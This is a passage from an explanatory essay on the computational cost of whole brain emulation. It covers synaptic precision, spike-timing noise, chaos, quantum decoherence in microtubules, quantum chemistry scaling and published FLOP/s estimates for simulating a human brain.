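Researchers can use simulations to test directly how much precision a network needs. Dasbach and colleagues used a cortex model with almost 80,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. Its synaptic strengths vary around their averages by about 10%, and the program normally stores each one with 64 bits. The researchers replaced these strengths with values from a short list and ran the model for 15 simulated minutes.

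Dasbach and colleagues then compared how fast the neurons fired, how irregular their spikes were, and how closely pairs of neurons fired together. They used the differences between two versions of the original model with different random connections as the standard for an acceptable match.

Simply rounding synaptic strengths to evenly spaced levels took about 16 levels, or 4 bits, to match the network's firing reliably. With fewer levels, rounding changed the spread of the strengths, which distorted the firing. Two levels were enough when the researchers chose them to preserve both the average and the spread. In a version where neurons also differed in how many connections they received, as in the original model, one value for each type of connection was enough. A neuron in this model responds mainly to the average and variability of its total input, and thousands of synapses contribute to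 both.

This result is good evidence that normal-looking activity doesn't depend on finely tuned synapses. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the model's synaptic strengths were random and never changed, so they stored no memories that rounding could destroy. Rounding also changed the timing of individual spikes. Only the synaptic strengths were rounded. The program still computed voltages and currents with 64-bit numbers.

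Learning seems to need somewhat more precision, at least while strengths are changing. In *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints*, a simulated network learned less well with 4-bit strengths than with continuous ones, but about as well with 6-bit strengths. A 4-bit strength can move only in steps of about 7% of its range, so ordinary rounding erases a change of 1%. When the researchers made the changes at random, the network learned almost as well with 4-bit strengths as with continuous ones. For example, a synapse that should change by 1% can move a whole step with a probability of 15%, which gives the right change on average.

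The number of bits needed to store a synapse's strength depends on the task. *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?* reports that a network could learn to detect inputs that fire together with 4 bits, and that 8 bits worked as well as 64. In *A compound memristive synapse model for statistical learning through STDP*, a network whose synapses had two possible strengths learned noisy but recognisable versions of handwritten digits. Both studies used small networks and simple tasks, and nobody has run the same test on anything like human memory.

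### Tolerance for a changing body

Brains also cope with large changes in their components. Body temperature and blood sugar vary during the day, and both affect neurons. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a 10-degree rise in temperature makes ion channels open and close about three times as fast, so a single degree changes their speed by about 12%. Yet people with a mild fever keep their memories and can still read. By comparison, a 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about seven decimal digits.

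The brain's tolerance of temperature changes is a good reason to doubt that it needs unlimited analogue accuracy, but a less convincing guide to how much accuracy it does need. A change in temperature affects nearby neurons in similar ways, and the brain may be able to compensate for it. The brain could therefore tolerate a shared change of 12% and still be sensitive to much smaller differences between neurons.

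### The timing of spikes

If spikes carry information in their exact timing, that timing could in principle have endless digits, but Eliasmith argues that noise makes most of them useless. He starts by dividing time into short bins and recording whether each contains a spike. For a neuron that fires 10 times per second, this gives at most about 5.5 bits per spike with 5-millisecond bins and 14.7 bits with 10-microsecond bins. Each halving of the bin width adds about one bit per spike, so the information per spike would grow without limit if neurons could use ever smaller bins.

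Experiments by Rieke and colleagues suggest that neurons use spike timing with only limited precision. Eliasmith reports that coding efficiency peaked with time bins of 0.4 milliseconds and fell when the bins were smaller. He estimates that a real spike carries about 3 to 7 bits and concludes that the brain is discrete in time, with steps of about a millisecond.

The timing of noisy spikes isn't strictly discrete, because a spike can still occur at any moment. But a simulation can round spike times without losing much information, as long as the rounding errors are smaller than the noise. A telephone line can transmit information at the same rate as a neuron without doing any of the neuron's processing. This is a counterexample to Eliasmith's further suggestion, as stated, that any system which transmits information at a similar rate should be able to process it as the brain does. The rate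 limits how much detail a simulation has to preserve, but the simulation still needs the right rules for what each neuron does with its input.

Some circuits need finer timing than a millisecond. People can locate a sound from a difference of roughly 10 microseconds between its arrival times at their two ears. Simulating those circuits with steps of 10 microseconds instead of one millisecond takes 100 times as many steps. This increase is a constant factor and applies only to the parts of the brain that need the finer timing.

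### Small differences that add up

The best reply to these measurements is that a difference too small to matter in one neuron may still matter across many. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a 50% chance of firing in some short period, and a weak signal raises that chance to 51%. Nobody could detect the change by watching one neuron for a moment, but the expected number of spikes rises from 5,000 to 5,100, while random variation typically changes the total by only about 50. A simulation that ignored every effect smaller than a single neuron's noise would miss the signal.

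A simulation may need more bits than any one neuron carries, but the number of extra bits is limited. If the noise in different neurons is independent, averaging over four times as many neurons adds one bit of precision. Averaging over all 86 billion neurons in the brain would add about 18 bits. If each neuron also contributed a thousand independent readings per second for an hour, that would add another 11. Adding the 4 or 5 bits of a single reading gives a total of about 34, which is less than the 53 bits of precision in the 64-bit numbers that scientific programs normally use.

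A simulation's accuracy depends on how it rounds as well as how many bits it keeps. Random rounding errors mostly cancel when a program averages over many neurons, as the neurons' own noise does. If the program always rounds down, every neuron gets an error in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. Dasbach and colleagues saw distorted firing after simple rounding for a similar reason: the rounding changed the spread of synaptic strengths across the whole network. They fixed this by choosing better values for the rounded strengths, without adding bits.

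Small differences can also matter when a neuron's voltage peaks close to the firing threshold, because they can determine whether the neuron fires. One extra spike can alter the timing of others, and in a chaotic network the difference keeps growing. A simulation with some of these errors may still reproduce the brain's typical behaviour, but not its exact spikes.

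## Would chaos or quantum effects make simulation exponentially hard?

Jeffrey Heninger's case against whole brain emulation, in a 2023 post for AI Impacts, starts from the way small differences grow. He points out that computer engineers work hard to keep every bit at 0 or 1 whatever the atoms underneath it are doing, and that brains have no such protection. A chance event in one molecule can affect a neuron, which can affect a network, which can affect what a person does. He says there is no "non-chaotic mesoscale", meaning no level between molecules and behaviour at which fluctuations average out.

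If Heninger is right, brains are unpredictable, but that alone doesn't mean that simulating them takes a lot of computation. To argue that it does, he compared brains with quantum computers in the discussion below his post. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could factor large numbers in polynomial time. Ordinary computers can factor them too, but the running time of every published method grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. Heninger suspects that neurons differ from bits in a similar way, because he thinks the behaviour of neurons probably depends on quantum physics.

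The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that different machines are fast at different things. An ordinary processor is faster than a graphics chip at a million multiplications that have to happen one after another, but slower at multiplying huge tables of numbers. Byrnes therefore accepts that Heninger's position is coherent, but says that supporting it would require naming a subproblem that neurons solve fast, that chips solve slowly, and that human-like intelligence has to solve. Quantum computers, for example, are fast at a calculation that makes factoring easy. Byrnes knows of no equivalent for neurons and finds it very implausible that one exists. He also doubts that chaos is useful for thinking, since AI researchers don't look for more chaos when they want a better algorithm.

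Heninger answered that every known case of human intelligence comes from a brain, and that brains are made of neurons, which behave very differently from bits. This difference may therefore matter for some of what brains do. He added that even if people knew how to model neurons, he would expect chips to run the models extremely slowly.

Byrnes and Heninger are partly arguing about different things. Byrnes is asking what it takes to match the brain's abilities, and his demand is fair for that question. But emulating a particular brain could take a lot of computing even if the parts that were hard to simulate did nothing useful, just as a hurricane takes a lot of computing to simulate even though it solves no problem. His reply therefore doesn't show that emulation is easy. Heninger's answer gives no reason to expect exponential growth. Soap films also behave very differently from bits, and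 "extremely slowly" could describe a large constant factor. Any exponential growth would have to come from the chaos or the quantum physics.

### How fast errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. One example is to repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. Starting from 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632. The gap grows from 0.001 to 0.032 in five steps, and three steps later the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.056.

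In binary, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, so each step uses up one bit. A computer that has the first 1,000 binary digits of the starting number can run 990 steps and still give the answer to 10 bits. The hard part is getting those digits, since the steps themselves take very little computation.

For systems that change continuously, the Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t they are typically

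δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

apart, until the gap is as large as the system allows. A system with a positive λ is chaotic if it also stays within bounds. (In the 1986 theorem of Vergis and colleagues, λ stood for the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast errors could grow. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which they do grow on average, and it can be far lower.)

To know the final state to n bits, a simulation has to start with about

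n + λt / ln 2

bits. Suppose λ is 10 per second, which is an illustrative figure. Over 10 seconds, errors grow by a factor of e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, and cancelling that out takes 100/0.693, or about 144, extra bits.

| Time simulated | Extra bits for each quantity, if λ = 10 per second |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 |
| 10 seconds | 144 |
| 1 minute | 866 |
| 1 hour | about 52,000 |

In a chaotic system, the error grows exponentially, but the number of digits needed to offset it grows only in proportion to the time simulated. Numbers with 154 bits are about three times as long as the ones scientific programs normally use.

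The amount of work still depends on the numerical method. Euler's method would need about 2^144 times as many steps to gain 144 bits of accuracy, but for smooth equations such as Hodgkin and Huxley's, with smooth inputs, a program can raise the order of its method instead. With schoolbook multiplication, the work then grows polynomially, with roughly the fifth power of the time simulated, so a run ten times as long takes up to 100,000 times the work.

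Predictions of real neural tissue can lose bits of precision faster or slower than in this example. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects measurements from several animals. For a group of coupled neurons from a guinea pig's brainstem, predictions lost one bit every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so predicting 10 seconds ahead would take 1,000 to 2,000 extra bits. For human epileptic seizures, they lost one bit every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the same 10 seconds would take only 20 to 33. For normal activity across the whole brain, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or just noise.

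### Why no copy can follow the original

Nobody could supply the 144 bits, because electric charge comes in discrete units. One ion crossing the membrane of a neuron with a typical capacitance of 100 picofarads changes its voltage by about 1.6 nanovolts. The neuron's range of about 100 millivolts contains about 60 million steps of that size, so 26 bits are enough to specify which step it is on. Further bits wouldn't describe anything about the neuron's charge. With λ at 10 per second, an error of a single ion grows to the full range in about 1.8 seconds.

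A perfect measurement at the start wouldn't help for long either, because heat keeps moving ions at random. To predict those movements, a simulator would have to track individual atoms. AI Impacts argues that even a superintelligence couldn't do this, since anyone who knew the motion of every atom could use that knowledge to break the second law of thermodynamics.

The same limit applies to copies made of living tissue. Suppose someone built a second brain with every molecule in the same place as in the first, and gave both the same sights and sounds. Ions would soon cross a membrane in one but not the other, and if the tissue is chaotic, the spikes would stop matching within seconds. Even another brain couldn't reproduce the first one's exact trajectory, so failing to reproduce it isn't a weakness specific to computers.

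### One extra spike in a rat's brain

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured how fast a small disturbance spreads in the part of an anaesthetised rat's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers.

The researchers first injected tiny pulses of current, each resembling the input from a synapse, into 40 neurons and counted how often a pulse caused a spike that wouldn't otherwise have happened. They estimated from this that one incoming spike has a 1.9% chance of causing an extra spike in the neuron that receives it. Each neuron connects to about 1,500 others, so one extra spike causes about 0.019 × 1,500, or 28, more (give or take 13). If nothing limited this growth, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds.

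The growth doesn't continue, because some of the extra spikes come from inhibitory neurons, which prevent other spikes. Extra and missing spikes increasingly cancel out until they occur at the same rate.

In a second experiment, the group triggered single spikes in one neuron and recorded its neighbours with a 16-channel probe. Based on their first experiment, they had predicted that the neighbours' firing rate would rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. It rose by 0.03 to 0.065 over the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the effect of the spike remained detectable for more than a tenth of a second.

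London and colleagues nevertheless concluded that individual spikes matter little. They calculated that extra and missing spikes constantly make a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts from one trial to the next, and that this variation carries no information. An extra spike changes the pattern of activity, but the new pattern can't be used to identify that spike. They infer that this part of the cortex probably relies on something that survives such disturbances, such as the average firing rate of many neurons. A code that depended on exact spike times would need large, fast jumps in voltage, and jumps big enough to time a spike to within a millisecond occurred only about once every three hours in each neuron.

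The anaesthetic may have made such jumps rarer than they are in an awake animal, as the group acknowledges. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues later recorded from awake mice feeling objects with their whiskers (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, 2015). In the layer of cortex they studied, more than 70% of spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. A strong, sudden input can apparently override the internal noise. This helps a simulation, because the same touches would tend to bring the simulated spikes back into agreement with the real ones.

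### What chaos leaves open

A network can keep its typical behaviour even when its exact spikes change. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network that infers which causes produced its input. Adding a very small amount of noise shifted the spike times noticeably but left the network's answers virtually as accurate as before. With 30 times as much noise, the activity looked completely different, but the answers were only modestly worse. This shows that one network built for one task can be robust in this way, but it doesn't show that the whole brain is.

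Heninger doesn't think that a deterministic program with a simple random number generator can model a complicated indeterministic system well. Whether it can depends on the kind of randomness. If the randomness comes from heat jostling ions, physicists know its statistics, and a program can draw random numbers with the same statistics. Those numbers would differ from the fluctuations in the real brain, but so would the fluctuations in a second brain. The generator would be too simple if the fluctuations had some hidden structure that affected behaviour, but nobody has identified one.

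A chaotic system is harder to simulate if it has several quite different patterns of activity and switches between them, as a brain does when it goes into a seizure. A small error could then change the kind of behaviour as well as its details. A good simulation would have to switch about as often as the original and in similar circumstances. That would take an accurate model and many runs to check it, but not hundreds of bits of precision.

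The evidence for Heninger's missing mesoscale is also mixed. AI Impacts finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at almost every scale, sometimes in the same tissue. Activity in a rabbit's olfactory bulb is chaotic until the rabbit smells something it has learned, then settles into a regular rhythm specific to that smell. This is probably the best candidate for useful chaos, but it also shows a brain suppressing small fluctuations. AI Impacts concludes that an unbroken chain of chaos from atoms to behaviour is hard to demonstrate, though likely in at least some parts of the brain some of the time.

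### Why quantum systems can take 2^n numbers

Quantum physics is a more promising source of exponential growth. A particle that can be "up" or "down" can also be in a superposition of the two, which takes two numbers, called amplitudes, to describe. The squared size of each amplitude gives the chance of finding the particle in the corresponding state.

Two such particles have four possible combinations, each with its own amplitude, and n particles have 2^n. If the particles are independent, a program can store just two amplitudes for each, or 2n altogether. This doesn't work if they are entangled. Suppose that only "both up" and "both down" have nonzero amplitudes. Finding one particle up then guarantees that the other is up, and separate descriptions of the two particles can't capture this. Storing all the amplitudes of 50 entangled particles takes about 18 million gigabytes, and each additional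 particle doubles that.

Some entangled systems have patterns that allow other shortcuts, but no known shortcut works for all of them. According to *Fault-tolerant quantum algorithms for quantum molecular systems* (2025), simulating how quantum systems change over time is as hard as any problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently.

A quantum effect can be easy to simulate, though. Some birds seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electrons in the retina, whose quantum state lasts at least 100 microseconds. That is remarkably long for warm, wet tissue, but two electron spins have just four combinations. The computation needed grows exponentially only with the number of particles entangled together, and the entanglement matters to a brain simulation only if it lasts long enough to affect what neurons do.

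### How long could a quantum state last in the brain?

Superpositions are fragile. If a water molecule bounces off a particle that is in two places at once, the molecule's path depends on where the particle was, and the superposition is in effect lost. Physicists call this decoherence. Afterwards the system behaves as though it were in one state or the other, so a simulation can choose one at random and follow only that one.

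Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. In that state, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell. Each ion collides with something about every 10^−14 seconds, and a single collision is enough to destroy the superposition, so it lasts about 10^−20 seconds. Brain processes take far longer, between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

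Tegmark also considered microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that microtubules carry out quantum computations that give rise to consciousness. Penrose thinks that human understanding includes something no computer can calculate, so their theory would make simulation impossible rather than exponentially hard. Tegmark calculated that the quantum states in microtubules would last about 10^−13 seconds, which is ten billion times too short to play a part in thinking.

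In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing. But they say Tegmark analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He assumed that the two states in the superposition were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In their theory, the atoms' positions in the two states differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less. They also object that his formula implies superpositions break down faster at lower temperatures, when experiments show the reverse.

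| Estimate | What is in superposition | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10^−20 to 10^−19 seconds |
| Tegmark | An electrical disturbance at two places on a microtubule | 10^−13 seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues | Two slightly different shapes of a microtubule's proteins | 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues, with shielding | The same, inside a gel that keeps the surrounding water orderly | 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds |

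Other physicists' estimates are inconclusive. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10^−9 seconds for microtubules under one set of assumptions and 10^−16 seconds under another. Only the estimate in the last row of the table reaches the timescale of thought, and it holds only if the gel shields the microtubules as well as Hagan and colleagues suppose.

Under their correction, the two superposed states differ by only the width of a nucleus. The superposition lasts longer because the states are almost the same, but that also means something would have to amplify the difference before it could affect a spike. Tegmark argues that once a quantum system in the brain influences neurons, it decoheres along with them.

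### Newer experiments

Since 2024, supporters of the microtubule theory have cited several experiments. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, a drug that stabilises microtubules made rats harder to anaesthetise. A later study broadly replicated this, according to the 2026 review *Quantum theories of consciousness*. The result is evidence that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules. It provides little evidence about whether microtubules perform quantum computation, because the drug could also affect their ordinary functions in neurons.

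Babcock and colleagues reported that microtubules at room temperature show superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light collectively. But if the molecules share a single packet of energy, describing their state takes only one amplitude for each molecule that could hold it, so n molecules require n numbers rather than 2^n.

Another group measured how far energy travels through microtubules. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the distance was 6.6 nanometres, and two anaesthetics reduced it to 5.6 and 5.8. The reduction fits the theory, but even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one of the 8-nanometre protein units that make up microtubules.

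*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that there is direct physical evidence of a large entangled state in the living human brain. The evidence is an unusual MRI signal that Kerskens and Pérez found in awake people and that correlated with their short-term memory. *Conscious active inference II*, which is sympathetic to the claim, acknowledges that another researcher has challenged this interpretation but replies that the critic offered no other explanation. An unexplained signal is weak evidence for entanglement across a brain. Some supporters are still asking for the basic measurement, and *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) argues that it is time to test directly for quantum coherence in microtubules.

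### Does ordinary chemistry take 2^n?

Every molecule in the brain contains entangled electrons, even if the brain has no exotic quantum states. If simulating ordinary molecules took exponential work, a simulation that included the brain's chemistry might be infeasible.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, examined the field's most common task, finding a molecule's lowest energy. The work required by exact digital methods grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. Chemists mostly use approximate methods, which rely on each electron being strongly entangled with only some of the others, usually those nearby. For chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, the work grew almost in proportion to the chain's length, and the error per atom stayed the same. In a simplified model of a magnetic material with up to 1,000 sites,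 the work grew almost in proportion to the number of sites.

A quantum computer isn't guaranteed to do better. It has to start from a state that resembles the answer, and for clusters of iron and sulphur, simple starting states resembled the answer exponentially less as the number of metal atoms increased. If a molecule's structure makes a good starting state easy to find, a digital method can often use that structure too. Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody has found evidence of an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry in general. They didn't rule it out for particular molecules, and they noted that computing requirements that grow only polynomially can still be impractically large.

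Their hardest example was the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom that bacteria use to take nitrogen from the air. It has long been a standard target for quantum computers, which would need 152 quantum bits to represent the usual model of it. Listing every amplitude of the model's quantum state would take up to 2^152 numbers, or about 6 × 10^45. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, avoided this by ranking the cluster's many competing states, most of which are fairly simple. They estimated its lowest energy on digital computers to about the accuracy chemists want, though the estimate relies on extrapolation. The largest part of the calculation took 2.8 million processor-core hours. They estimate that the same work would take 46 seconds on an ideally efficient supercomputer,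 compared with a recent estimate of 8.6 hours for a future quantum computer.

Koh, Gratsea and colleagues compared the monetary costs of quantum and digital methods in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (November 2026). At an assumed, optimistic price of $7,000 an hour for a quantum computer, digital methods were cheaper for six of seven chemical systems. For the FeMo-cofactor, which was cheaper depended on the digital method and the extrapolation used.

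By contrast, *Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods* (Leimkuhler and Whaley, 2025) proves that digital computers can't efficiently simulate some of the quantum circuits chemists might use, assuming a stronger version of P ≠ NP. Like the theorem about complexity blowup, this result concerns the worst case. The energy calculations also leave out how molecules move and react over time, where the case for quantum computers is stronger. Lee and colleagues draw no conclusion about these dynamics, but point out that heavy atoms often move as classical physics predicts, and that strong interactions with the surroundings can make the simulation easier.

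The difficulty of simulating quantum effects in a brain depends mainly on how many particles are entangled in a way that affects its behaviour. If decoherence keeps each protein's quantum state separate from its neighbours', a program can treat the proteins one at a time. Each protein might take an enormous amount of work, even 2^k for some large k, but doubling the number of proteins would only double the total. Brains also contain vast numbers of copies of the same few thousand proteins, so a chemist could calculate or measure the rates once for each type, and a simulation could reuse them without computing any quantum amplitudes.

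## How much computing would a whole brain need?

An overhead can make a simulation impractical even if the overhead doesn't grow exponentially. Counting the operations in a brain simulation gives a rough idea of how large the overhead is. But that count is a poor guide to running time if a digital computer can't handle billions of cells that all work at once, so this section discusses the brain's parallelism first.

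### One processor for many neurons

Suppose N units all change at the same moment, each responding to the others' previous states. A single processor can reproduce this with two lists, one for the units' current states and one for their next states. It works out each unit's next state from the first list and writes it in the second. When it has done this for all N units, it swaps the lists and starts again. The order in which it updates the units doesn't matter, because each update uses only the old states. Since the processor updates one unit at a time, it takes about N times as many steps as N units working together.

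Updating 86 billion neurons once per time step, at 1,000 steps per second, takes 8.6 × 10^13 updates for each second of brain activity. A processor that completes a billion updates per second would need 86,000 seconds, or about a day. If 100,000 such processors shared the work evenly and without delays, they would finish in 0.86 seconds, slightly faster than the brain.

Digital hardware can compensate for much of its disadvantage because its parts are fast. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* puts neurons' highest firing rates at around 1,000 spikes per second and a chip's clock rate at nearly a billion cycles per second. One circuit can therefore simulate many neurons in turn.

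### Moving the data

In practice, processors spend much of their time idle while data arrives from memory. A synapse stores its strength where it acts on a signal, but a conventional computer keeps numbers in memory, separate from the processor that does the arithmetic, so it has to fetch every synaptic strength before using it.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) simulated 86 billion model neurons on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Each GPU could perform about 9 trillion operations per second and read a trillion bytes per second from its own memory. If a program stores each connection strength in 4 bytes and uses it for one addition, the GPU can fetch only 250 billion strengths per second, so it uses less than 3% of its computing capacity.

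Moving data also takes energy. According to *Brain Efficiency*, carrying 10^15 bits across the 3 centimetres between a GPU and its memory takes almost 3 kilojoules. A program that moved that much data 100 times per second would use 300 kilowatts, compared with about 20 watts for the brain. If the program fetched each synapse's strength only when a spike arrived there, about once per second, it would use 3 kilowatts.

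A whole-brain simulation has to run on many machines, which exchange messages about which neurons have fired. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it must complete 10,000 rounds of calculations and messages every second to run as fast as the brain. Adding machines shortens the calculations but not the time a message takes to arrive, so beyond some point more machines don't make the simulation faster.

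These bottlenecks have worsened relative to processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has grown about threefold, the rate at which chips can read memory 1.6-fold, and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Some engineers have responded by designing chips that combine memory and processing.

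Even so, the work of moving data doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the brain. Doubling the number of synapses doubles the number of strengths to fetch. Even if every machine had to send messages to every other, doubling the number of machines would only roughly quadruple the number of messages.

### Building an estimate

A simple estimate has one part for neurons and one for synapses:

operations per second = (neurons × updates per second × operations per update) + (synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike)

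The usual unit is the floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) collects evidence on most of these quantities. Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 10^14 to 10^15. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, partly because spikes take so much energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

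Simulating 10^11 neurons, with 1,000 updates per second and 10 operations per update, takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^14 synapses, with one spike per second and one operation per spike (adding the synapse's strength to the voltage), takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The neurons take more computing, even though each has about a thousand synapses, because the program updates every neuron a thousand times per second and each synapse only about once.

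The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10^15 | 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Ten times as many synapses | 10^15 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Ten spikes per second | 10^15 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 100 operations per spike | 10^15 | 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| Every synapse updated every millisecond | 10^15 | 10^17 | about 10^17 |
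| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 × 10^17 | 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| A deep neural network in place of each neuron | 2 × 10^21 | included | 2 × 10^21 |

The total depends far more on how detailed the model of each neuron is than on anything else. Choosing a higher estimate for the number of synapses or the firing rate barely doubles it, whereas choosing the most complicated neuron model in the table multiplies it by almost two million. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) starts with 10^9 FLOP/s for a fruit fly, based on neurons, synapses and firing rates, then multiplies by about a million to allow for computation inside each neuron.

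### A deep network to imitate one neuron

The last row of the table comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* by Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020; final version 2021). They began with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from the fifth layer of the cortex. They sent random spikes to the model's 1,278 synapses and trained an artificial neural network to predict its voltage and output spikes one millisecond at a time.

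The network that did this accurately had seven layers with 128 units each. Its voltage predictions were typically off by 0.71 millivolts and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it gave the one with the spike a higher spike probability 99% of the time.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage as well as on the incoming signal, so a synapse's effect depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to match it.

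The seven-layer network does about 9.2 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Using fewer layers would reduce the computation. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the results of Beniaguev and colleagues show that accuracy almost stops improving after four layers. But removing the other three would save only 1.7 million of the 9.2 million multiplications, if the remaining layers keep their width. The first layer, which receives the last 35 milliseconds of input from every synapse, accounts for about 5.7 million.

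However, most of the first layer's multiplications are by zero, because at one spike per second per synapse, only about 45 of its roughly 45,000 inputs would be spikes. A program that skipped the zeros and used four layers would need about a fifth of the original computing, or 3 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s for a whole brain. That is still hundreds of thousands of times the starting estimate.

But the study doesn't show that a neuron needs this much computing. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network may exist. Their network also ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated, so it can speed up simulations as well as measure a neuron's complexity. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes later work by Oláh and colleagues, who used artificial networks to speed up simulations of realistic neurons.

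The computing required also depends on what the simulation has to predict. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel found that a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation in a detailed pyramidal cell model. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that studies like theirs predicted the average firing rate, while Beniaguev and colleagues used a larger network to predict activity at each millisecond. If the brain's typical behaviour depends mostly on firing rates, a simulation may not need the larger network.

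### Why published estimates disagree

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) made an early estimate of 10^16 operations per second by multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second. He then checked the estimate in two other ways.

Energy use provides one check on such estimates. Sending a nerve impulse one millimetre along an insulated axon takes about 5 × 10^−15 joules, so 10 watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 such steps per second. Merkle estimated that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre, so the same limit applies to synapse operations. With 10^15 synapses, each could handle only about two impulses per second, so his assumption of 10 per second was probably too high.

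His other check started from the retina, which he estimated does about 10^10 additions per second. He scaled this up by the number of cells to get 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. He settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and also gives most weight to signals between cells. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, with a median of around 10^15 for one type of brain model. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He is estimating how much computing would be enough, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river but not whether fewer would do.

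In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a particular brain at several levels of detail, from groups of neurons to individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants seemed to expect that the right level lay between a network of spiking neurons, which would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and the chemical reactions of metabolism, which would need 10^25. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists, but even their range spans a factor of ten million.

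| Estimate | What it covers | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle | Impulses at synapses, checked against energy and the retina | 10^13 to 10^16 |
| Carlsmith | Enough computing to match the brain's abilities | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Dettmers | Interactions between synapses and branches of dendrites | 10^21 |
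| Sandberg and Bostrom | Metabolism | 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Tim Dettmers estimated in 2015 that a whole brain would need 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He considered this a lower limit because it leaves out most of what proteins and genes do. His calculation multiplies the number of synapses on each neuron by the number of branches in its dendrites (input fibres). It then multiplies by 25 to combine each of five recent time steps for the synapses with each of five for the branches.

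Steven Byrnes objects that this estimate allows an operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, though most synapses aren't on any given branch. A program could process each synapse once, add up the results on each branch, and then combine the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, this would take about 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million.

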